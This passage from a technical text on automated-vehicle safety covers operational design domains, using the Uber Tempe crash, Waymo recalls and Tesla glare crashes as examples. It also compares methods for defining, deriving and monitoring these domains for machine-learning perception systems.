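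According to the NTSB, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and its design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. This was a mistaken assumption about where the vehicle would operate. Someone who walked the route might have questioned it, because the strip between the carriageways had a brick feature that looked like a path and four signs telling people not to cross there. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in a day on about 500 feet (150 metres) of the road, although a nearby event had probably raised the number.

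The NTSB's account of the software doesn't include how many people crossing between junctions, or pushing bicycles at night, appeared in the training data. More such examples might have made the classification steadier, but they would not have changed the rule that discarded a person's past movement whenever the software reclassified them. Uber changed that rule after the crash. The failure therefore belongs among those inside the ODD, where it is well established that the software mishandled the situation but unknown whether the training data was adequate.

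The crash had other causes too. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber also kept Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking off while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement.

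### School buses, floods and chains

Waymo's recalls are more recent examples. In these recalls, Waymo usually changes the software in cars it owns, so no one has to bring a car to a garage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, publishes the recall notices, but the manufacturer writes them.

School buses are the clearest example of automated vehicles mishandling a familiar condition. American drivers must normally stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some Waymo cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early. An August 2025 software release had changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users, so it sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and needing to get out of the way.

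Waymo's August software release introduced a fault that put making way for other vehicles ahead of waiting for a school bus. The feature for not blocking buses was older than the fault. School buses were inside the operational design domain (ODD), and the cars had responded to them by stopping, so a lack of bus images in the training data is an unlikely explanation. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. By mid-November, it had corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars. The August release had needed a test in which each car had to wait until the bus lights went off.

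In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The perception system had detected the hazard, so the immediate failure was in the car's response. It is unclear from the notice whether the developers had enough recordings of floods on faster roads to teach the system to stop.

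Waymo narrowed the ODD as an interim remedy. On the day of the incident, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. This took the flooded road out of the permitted conditions without changing what the cars had learned. It is a sensible emergency measure, but it works only if Waymo knows which local roads flood, and when.

The public record is less informative about an earlier recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars with software from before November 2024. The recall followed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, in which nobody was injured. Such barriers are common in car parks and driveways. The training data may have contained too few of them, annotators may not have labelled them, or the sensors may have captured too little of a thin chain. Each explanation calls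 for a different remedy, and the report doesn't establish which one is right.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Roadworks have caused Waymo's most persistent problem on freeways.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software of 3,871 cars to recognize the zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down near them. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

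The problem came back when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), which also reports a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The article's title overstates the order, which applied only to California, but Waymo itself extended the pause to its other markets. The department called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

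Waymo then issued two recalls. In late November, Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that one recall covered 4,488 cars and followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy yet, so the cars were staying off freeways. The other recall concerned manual traffic control. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

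The ODD description can be read as including or excluding closed lanes. It included freeways, and a freeway service will regularly pass roadworks. But the car should never drive in a lane that the authorities have closed. On that second reading, the roadworks beside the open lanes were inside the ODD, the closed lanes were outside it, and the cars failed to detect the boundary between them. On either reading, the training and test data need to include cones, ramp signs and closed lanes, even though the car must not enter a closed lane.

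The two reasons in the July notice also point to different failures. A car that doesn't recognize a construction zone may have had too few examples in its data. A car that recognizes the cones but swerves between them to avoid something else has a problem with how it prioritizes. Waymo joined these causes with "and/or", so the notice doesn't establish how many of the cars had each problem. The problem recurred in autumn, so the summer's changes were insufficient, but this doesn't show whether Waymo had collected data on too few kinds of roadworks or had fixed the wrong part of the system.

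The hand-signal recall is similarly ambiguous. Cars that fail to *stay* stopped have presumably stopped first, perhaps for the officer or for the traffic ahead. If they stopped for the traffic, they may never have recognized the signal.

### Glare, fog and dust

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving requires constant supervision by a driver behind the wheel. In October 2024, after four crashes, the US regulator NHTSA began examining how the system behaves in poor visibility, in an inquiry covering about 2.4 million cars, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency (新华社).

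By July 2026, NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek, reports that sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras. NHTSA had reached the engineering analysis stage, after which it either closes a case or pushes for a recall. It had asked Tesla for material related to an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us". In 2021, Tesla had announced that it would remove the forward radar from two of its models and rely on cameras.

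It is hard to tell whether these crashes happened outside the ODD. Fog could have been outside it, because a driver assistance system does not have to prevent its use there. Low sun is as hard to exclude from the ODD here as it was for the shuttle.

More training data may not solve the problem. If glare turns a whole region of the image white, the pixels there contain no information about a pedestrian, and more training images won't restore it. A team can test this by asking people to label the impaired images. If careful annotators can find the pedestrian and the model can't, more examples of glare are likely to help. If the annotators can't find the pedestrian either, the team needs another sensor, a lower speed, or a way to detect that the camera is blinded and warn the driver in time.

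Outsiders need the images and the vehicle's records to answer such questions. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about crashes involving Tesla's systems. Even if a system was switched on, it may not have caused the crash, and visibility may have played no part.

### What average crash rates leave out

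A list of failures gives a poor idea of how safe a vehicle is overall. In November 2026, Fortune reported on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company did the analysis itself, but the distance is large, and the recalls above don't contradict the result, since the school bus recall, for example, involved no collisions.

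As in the sum for deployment error, a rare but dangerous condition barely changes the average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a freeway closure, and a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. The overall crash rate would be only about 1% higher than if closures were as safe as other roads, even though the added risk would matter to the people working there.

Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows the same limitation. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle. Those totals would not have drawn attention to people crossing between junctions. The ten-year crash history for the stretch of road in Tempe also included no pedestrian injuries or deaths.

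To judge how well the vehicles handle a particular condition, one needs to know how often they met it as well as how often they failed. Waymo's July notice lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. That would be a terrible record over 100 closures and a much better one over 100,000, but the notice doesn't give the number of closures the vehicles met.

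## Discovering the domain during development or deriving it from data

Waymo narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) on the day one of its cars drove into floodwater, years after the company began carrying passengers. If an ODD keeps changing, a team might reasonably ask why it should write one before it has any recordings. It could instead find the vehicle's limits by testing, calculate them from the recordings, or collect so much data that it doesn't need to define an ODD.

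### Finding the limits by testing

Heyn and colleagues found that data variation depends on knowing the environment in advance, and also reported that companies discover the ODD jointly during development. A system safety engineer told them that the team looks for triggering events, which are conditions that can make the system behave dangerously, such as a low sun in front of the camera. The team then improves the function or restricts where the function may operate, and tests again. It repeats this until the remaining events are acceptable, and the accumulated restrictions form the ODD.

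In their supplier study, Heyn and colleagues found no settled order for defining the ODD and choosing use cases. One engineer they spoke to begins with a use case, identifies the surroundings in which it takes place, and works out the ODD from those surroundings and the state of the vehicle. Another begins with an initial ODD and keeps only the use cases that fit inside it. As the team learns what the system can do, it widens the ODD and admits more use cases, going "back and forth" until the two match.

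Suppose the shuttle's main job is to take patients from the station to a hospital on a steep, cobbled hill. A team that starts with this use case will plan to record the hill before data collection begins. Starting with flat, dry streets may produce a working shuttle sooner, but the team could take a year to notice that it has no recordings of cobbles. For planning data collection, starting with the use case seems better.

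Both engineers describe how they find a vehicle's limits. A team has to test the shuttle to learn whether its camera works at dusk, but it can check whether the road to the hospital has cobbles without testing the vehicle. The team can therefore investigate the environment before recording any data and still discover the ODD later.

A team can also make triggering events disappear from the loop by excluding them from the ODD. The pedestrian detector in the example of two towns had an error of 11.6% in the northern town, above the 5% the manufacturer tolerates. If the team excludes snow, the error over the remaining driving is (0.8 + 1.8) / 0.70 = 3.7%. The detector now passes without having improved, but the shuttle can no longer do 30% of the driving the town bought it for. The town may accept this, but it and the team should agree beforehand on how much of the town's driving the final ODD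 must include.

Repeated testing can also mislead the team. Suppose it tries 20 possible exclusions that make no real difference, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to help on the test set. The chance that at least one appears to help is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team should therefore test its final ODD on recordings it did not use to choose that ODD.

### Keeping track of a provisional ODD

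Published methods provide for changes to the description. The 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on refining the definition of the input space, and BSI's road sign use case has a section on refining that definition together with the safety requirements. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the safety analysis of an AI system can lead to changes in both the system's safety requirements and how the team generates data.

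These methods still begin with a description of the domain. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) proposes an iterative version of the V-model, a standard engineering process that pairs each design stage with a testing stage. In the first loop, the team defines the ODD for the driving function, translates it into an ODD that describes the data, and only then designs the software architecture and the dataset. The team revises all of these in later loops.

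Revision is affordable if the team numbers each version of the ODD and stores that number with every dataset. The shuttle's history might look like this:

| Version | Change to the ODD | Reason | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Dry streets, up to 50 km/h, no trams | Working assumptions | Record both districts |
| 0.2 | Rain below 2.5 mm/h added | Weather records show how much service the exclusion costs | Keep everything and record more in rain |
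| 0.3 | Speed in rain limited to 30 km/h | Test results | Move faster recordings in rain to the tests outside the ODD |
| 0.4 | Trams added in one district | The council announces a new line | Search old images for trams and record in a town that has them |

Version 0.3 takes an afternoon because a program can sort existing recordings by speed and rainfall, while version 0.4 could take months. Narrowing an ODD usually takes much less work than widening it, so a team that is unsure whether to include a condition should lean towards recording some of it.

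Sorting works only if the crew stored the speed and rainfall with each recording. The crew should also store conditions that the current ODD doesn't mention. Rabe proposes formal links in both directions between datasets and ODDs. An engineer who changes the entry for trams could then find every affected recording, and one who deletes a recording could see which part of the ODD has lost its evidence.

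The team uses its log of assumptions to see what to recheck before each new version. It marked "no trams" as an assumption in version 0.1, so it knows to go back to the council.

### Calculating an ODD from recordings

In their interviews on training data, Heyn and colleagues list the dependence of the operational design domain (ODD) on available data as a challenge. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use this dependence as a method, calculating the ODD from recordings that a team already has.

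Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter, such as speed and rainfall. A program then surrounds each point with a bell-shaped curve. The height of the curve at a condition x is the local affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 further away. If a curve has the same width w in every direction, its height at distance d is:

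αᵢ(x) = e^(−½ (d / w)²)

The program combines the local affinities into one number between 0 and 1:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

The symbol ∏ means the program multiplies the terms for all recordings. A condition belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the shuttle has never driven at 40 km/h in light rain, but two recordings are close to that condition, with local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5. The combined affinity is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the condition is inside the ODD, although neither recording alone would reach the threshold.

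The program sets each curve's width from the spacing of the data. Points with close neighbours get wider curves that bridge the gaps between them, while an isolated point gets a narrow one, so a single odd recording adds little to the ODD. Before setting the widths, the program merges records that differ by less than the equipment can measure, so a shuttle waiting at a red light doesn't enlarge the ODD by recording the same scene hundreds of times. But the ODD's shape also doesn't show how often each condition occurs, which the team would need to know to estimate the deployment distribution.

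Engineers can add points they know are outside the ODD and set a maximum affinity for them. If the affinity at a point exceeds its maximum, the program keeps narrowing whichever curve contributes most there until it no longer does. Suppose the shuttle's engineers decide that 40 km/h in light rain is unsafe and allow an affinity of at most 0.1. If each step halves the square of a curve's width, it squares that curve's local affinity, so the first step reduces one curve's affinity from 0.6 to 0.36 and the second reduces another's from 0.5 to 0.25. After five steps, the combined affinity has fallen from 0.8 to 0.08.

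The team sets the threshold using recordings it set aside at the start. It decides what share of valid conditions it is willing to exclude by mistake. If that share is 10% and there are 99 recordings, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among them.

### How well the calculated ODD matches a known one

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial regions whose shape they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. For a banana-shaped region, the overlap with the true region was 0.775 for the calculated ODD and 0.338 for the hull, which also filled in the hollow side of the banana. For a ring, the two overlaps were almost equal, but the hull included the hole.

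They then used data from two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. They had 622,110 recorded states for the first system and 385,925 for the second, as well as an independent definition of each system's ODD. They tested each calculated ODD on a million conditions.

More than 99% of the conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the calibrated threshold, it found only 59% of the valid conditions for the first system and 46% for the second. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold to exclude about 10% of further recordings from the same source. It excluded far more of the known ODD because the recordings did not cover large parts of it.

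The new method made fewer errors when it was given points known to lie outside the ODD. In a separate test, the researchers removed a region from the first system's ODD. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points from that region, while the new method accepted 4.2%. When the researchers supplied recorded points from the region as known outside points, the new method's rate fell to 0.55%. This correction applies only where somebody has supplied such points, so an unsafe condition that nobody thought of can remain inside the ODD.

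The aviation test had an independently written ODD to compare with the calculated one, but a team that relies on the calculation alone has no such reference. If the shuttle's crew recorded only in the southern town, the calculated ODD will contain no snow, even if the team plans to deliver the shuttle to the northern town. It will describe the recordings accurately, and they will cover almost all of it, because the program built it from them.

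Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD shows where data are dense and can contain unsafe conditions that someone happened to record. They didn't test what happens when conditions in operation differ from those during development, and they don't intend the method to replace expert knowledge altogether.

People still have to choose the parameters, because a program can't draw a boundary for rainfall if nobody recorded it. Some parameters are also hard to compare by distance. In the aviation data, the program treated bearings of −179° and 179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°. Road types and sign classes would cause similar problems, since there is no natural way to measure how different a roundabout is from a level crossing.

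The method would be most useful to a team that already has recordings from the right place. If the town's buses carry cameras, for instance, a calculated ODD could reveal combinations of speed, rain and light that the engineers had missed. The team could then compare it with the written ODD. A condition that is inside the written ODD but has a low affinity needs more recordings. If a condition has a high affinity but the written ODD excludes it, either the crew recorded outside the ODD or the town regularly has conditions the shuttle isn't designed for.

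### How aviation uses data to refine a written domain

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) also call their approach data-centric in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, but they begin with requirements. Engineers write down the conditions in which the aircraft must operate, then assign part of that domain to each component and finally to the trained model.

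Their example is a component for use during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train a model on them, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The component containing the model must still handle the lower airports, perhaps with conventional software.

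Engineers may also learn from experience that the original domain was too small. For example, cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the system was also meant for cargo aircraft, a requirement was missing, and the actual operating domain extends to Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues therefore have engineers analyse data from outside the specified ODD and decide whether to extend the ODD.

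This arrangement would suit the shuttle. If the crew has no recordings of snow, the engineers can exclude snow from the detector's domain. It still snows in the town, so the service needs a plan for those days, such as a replacement bus. A team that calculated its ODD only from recordings could easily overlook the need for such a plan.

In Kaakai and colleagues' scheme, the most troublesome data are "novelty" data, which lie inside the ODD according to its listed parameters but would lie outside if the list included another relevant one. In their example, the domain has limits for speed and altitude but none for air temperature. In warmer air, the model receives a speed that looks ordinary, but its response is wrong for the actual conditions. A monitor may be unable to detect this because it checks only the listed parameters. Collecting more recordings with the same parameters might not reveal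 the problem.

### Examining what the model has learned

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to the usual practice of describing a domain in human terms such as fog, junctions and buses. A neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions in which it works may not follow human categories at all. They show a photograph of street art on a building that a detector labelled as a bus. A human-written operational design domain would give no reason to expect trouble there, so engineers who rely on it too heavily may become falsely confident.

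Ryan and McDermid would keep the written domain. Developers would first use it to design the model, then examine the trained model to find out where it actually works. Next, they would look for ways to make the whole system safe despite the gaps, and would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it. Ryan and McDermid doubt that adding ever more unusual cases to the training data is worthwhile, because it fills a few gaps without removing the mismatch between the written domain and where the model works.

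A runway-detection experiment supports their concern. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario and colleagues trained a small detector only on images taken from aircraft positions and angles inside the ODD. They tested it on 2,212 images of other runways, some taken from outside the ODD. Their results imply that it made mistakes on about 20% of the images inside the ODD and 22% of those outside, so knowing whether an image was inside the ODD barely helped predict whether the detector would be right.

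That is only one, rather crude test. The program checked position and angle but had no weather data, and the researchers counted a detection as correct only if the boxes overlapped by at least 0.7. A better description might separate the easy images from the hard ones. Still, a team should measure its model's errors within the ODD before assuming they are low.

Ryan and McDermid admit they are "unsure how feasible" their approach is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use. Retraining can also change where the model works, and the team then has to repeat the safety analysis. The paper is a position paper and contains no experiment.

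It also cites the death in Tempe as an example of a model that did not represent its domain correctly. The example fits only partly, because the designers themselves made the mistaken assumption about jaywalking, and a more accurate written description of that street would have contradicted that assumption.

A data team benefits from describing test images in more detail than the ODD requires. If the detector fails beside murals, the team can use those descriptions to find what the failures have in common, then decide whether to record more murals or use another sensor. It can do this only after training a model, so it still needs some basis for choosing the first recordings.

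### Collecting so much that nobody needs a description

A company with a very large fleet might argue that it can skip most of this work because its cars will eventually encounter nearly everything, including things no committee would list, and a sufficiently large model will learn from all of it. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles would have occurred about 900 times in the 9 billion miles behind Tesla's data collection, more than any recording crew could capture.

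The argument is strong where the fleet already drives. Customers take their cars to the places where they would use an automated version, so the company can observe the deployment environment directly and use its recordings to correct a poor written description. Waymo also reports finding fewer new local characteristics with each city, which is encouraging.

But a fleet records data only where it drives, so Waymo had to send cars elsewhere to find snow. A new entrant or a supplier may have no fleet.

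A team can estimate how much remains unseen even in familiar places. Suppose it sorts n randomly chosen scenes into kinds, and f of those kinds appear exactly once. By a standard estimate named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next scene will be of a new kind is about:

f / n

If a million recorded scenes include 200 kinds that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next scene will be of a new kind is 1 in 5,000. If each scene lasts a minute, one car meets a new kind every 83 hours on average, and a fleet of 1,000 cars meets about 12 an hour. Most will be harmless. The estimate applies only to the places where the scenes were recorded, and someone has to decide what counts as a new kind.

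More data may also bring diminishing returns. Heyn and colleagues, citing earlier research on language, state that improving deep learning often requires exponential growth in training data. If ten times as much data halves the error, reducing the error to a hundredth takes about 4.4 million times as much. Deliberately collecting examples of the missing conditions could require far less data.

General-purpose models are improving quickly, and one may eventually drive equally well everywhere. Its developer would then need much less local training data, but would still need a list of operating conditions to choose the test data.

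### What monitoring can do in an unfamiliar place

A vehicle could also carry a runtime monitor that stops it in unfamiliar conditions. This would reduce the harm from an incomplete description of the domain, provided the monitor detected the relevant conditions.

Dario and colleagues compared three such monitors on their runway detector. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were inside the ODD. Another rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, complexity or amount of edges compared with the training data. The third used signals inside the detector to predict when it would be wrong. The table shows error rates, calculated from their results, among the images that each monitor rejected and accepted.

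| Monitor | Images rejected | Error among rejected images | Error among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | | 20.2% |
| ODD limits | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Signals inside the detector | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the detector's mistakes, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the mistakes. Rejected images that the detector had handled correctly amounted to 31% of the total. Dario and colleagues conclude that the resulting availability isn't good enough for safety-critical use.

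The monitor for unusual images worked much better on images the researchers had deliberately damaged. With the heaviest digital noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected every one. But with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those mistakes. This kind of monitor can protect a shuttle against some camera faults and sudden changes in the weather, but a team has to test it on each kind of change it is meant to catch.

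Monitors also need a specification. Heyn and colleagues note that a team must decide at design time what a monitor should measure, and five of their ten interviewees struggled to choose suitable metrics. Computing power in a car is also limited. One interviewee said that requiring a second opinion reduced the share of real objects the system reported, and another objected to teams that rely on the monitor for safety and neglect the model. The researchers recommend dividing the safety requirements between the two, which again gives the team requirements for its training data.

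A monitor that reads written definitions could make an ODD easier to change. Ünal and colleagues tested whether general models that process both images and text can recognize ODD conditions without task-specific training. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. The tested models did best when their instructions defined the conditions and divided the work among simulated specialists, for example in weather and signs. To add a condition, someone would still have to write its definition, but such a model may not need the new training images that a conventional detector would.

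Developers also need to know the place for the shuttle to stop safely. Suppose the shuttle pulls over because its monitor correctly detects that the street ahead is unlike anything in its training data. If the developers didn't know that the town has trams, the shuttle may stop on the tracks.

### What the alternatives still need

A team that waited for a final ODD before recording would never start, but the alternatives to writing one first still depend on an earlier decision about location. An engineer who begins with a use case has a location in mind, and one who begins with a small ODD should too. Christensen and colleagues' calculation needs recordings from some location, and it can't establish that the location was the right one. Ryan and McDermid use a human-written domain to design the model they want to examine. The owner of a large fleet can rely less on guesswork by looking at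 what customers encounter, but only on the roads those customers use.

How much a team needs to write down in advance therefore varies. A carmaker whose customers already drive on the roads in question can start with a short list of conditions and correct it using data from its fleet. A supplier about to pay for a million labels on behalf of an unnamed customer needs a fuller description, because it has no fleet data to reveal its mistakes and correcting them will be expensive.
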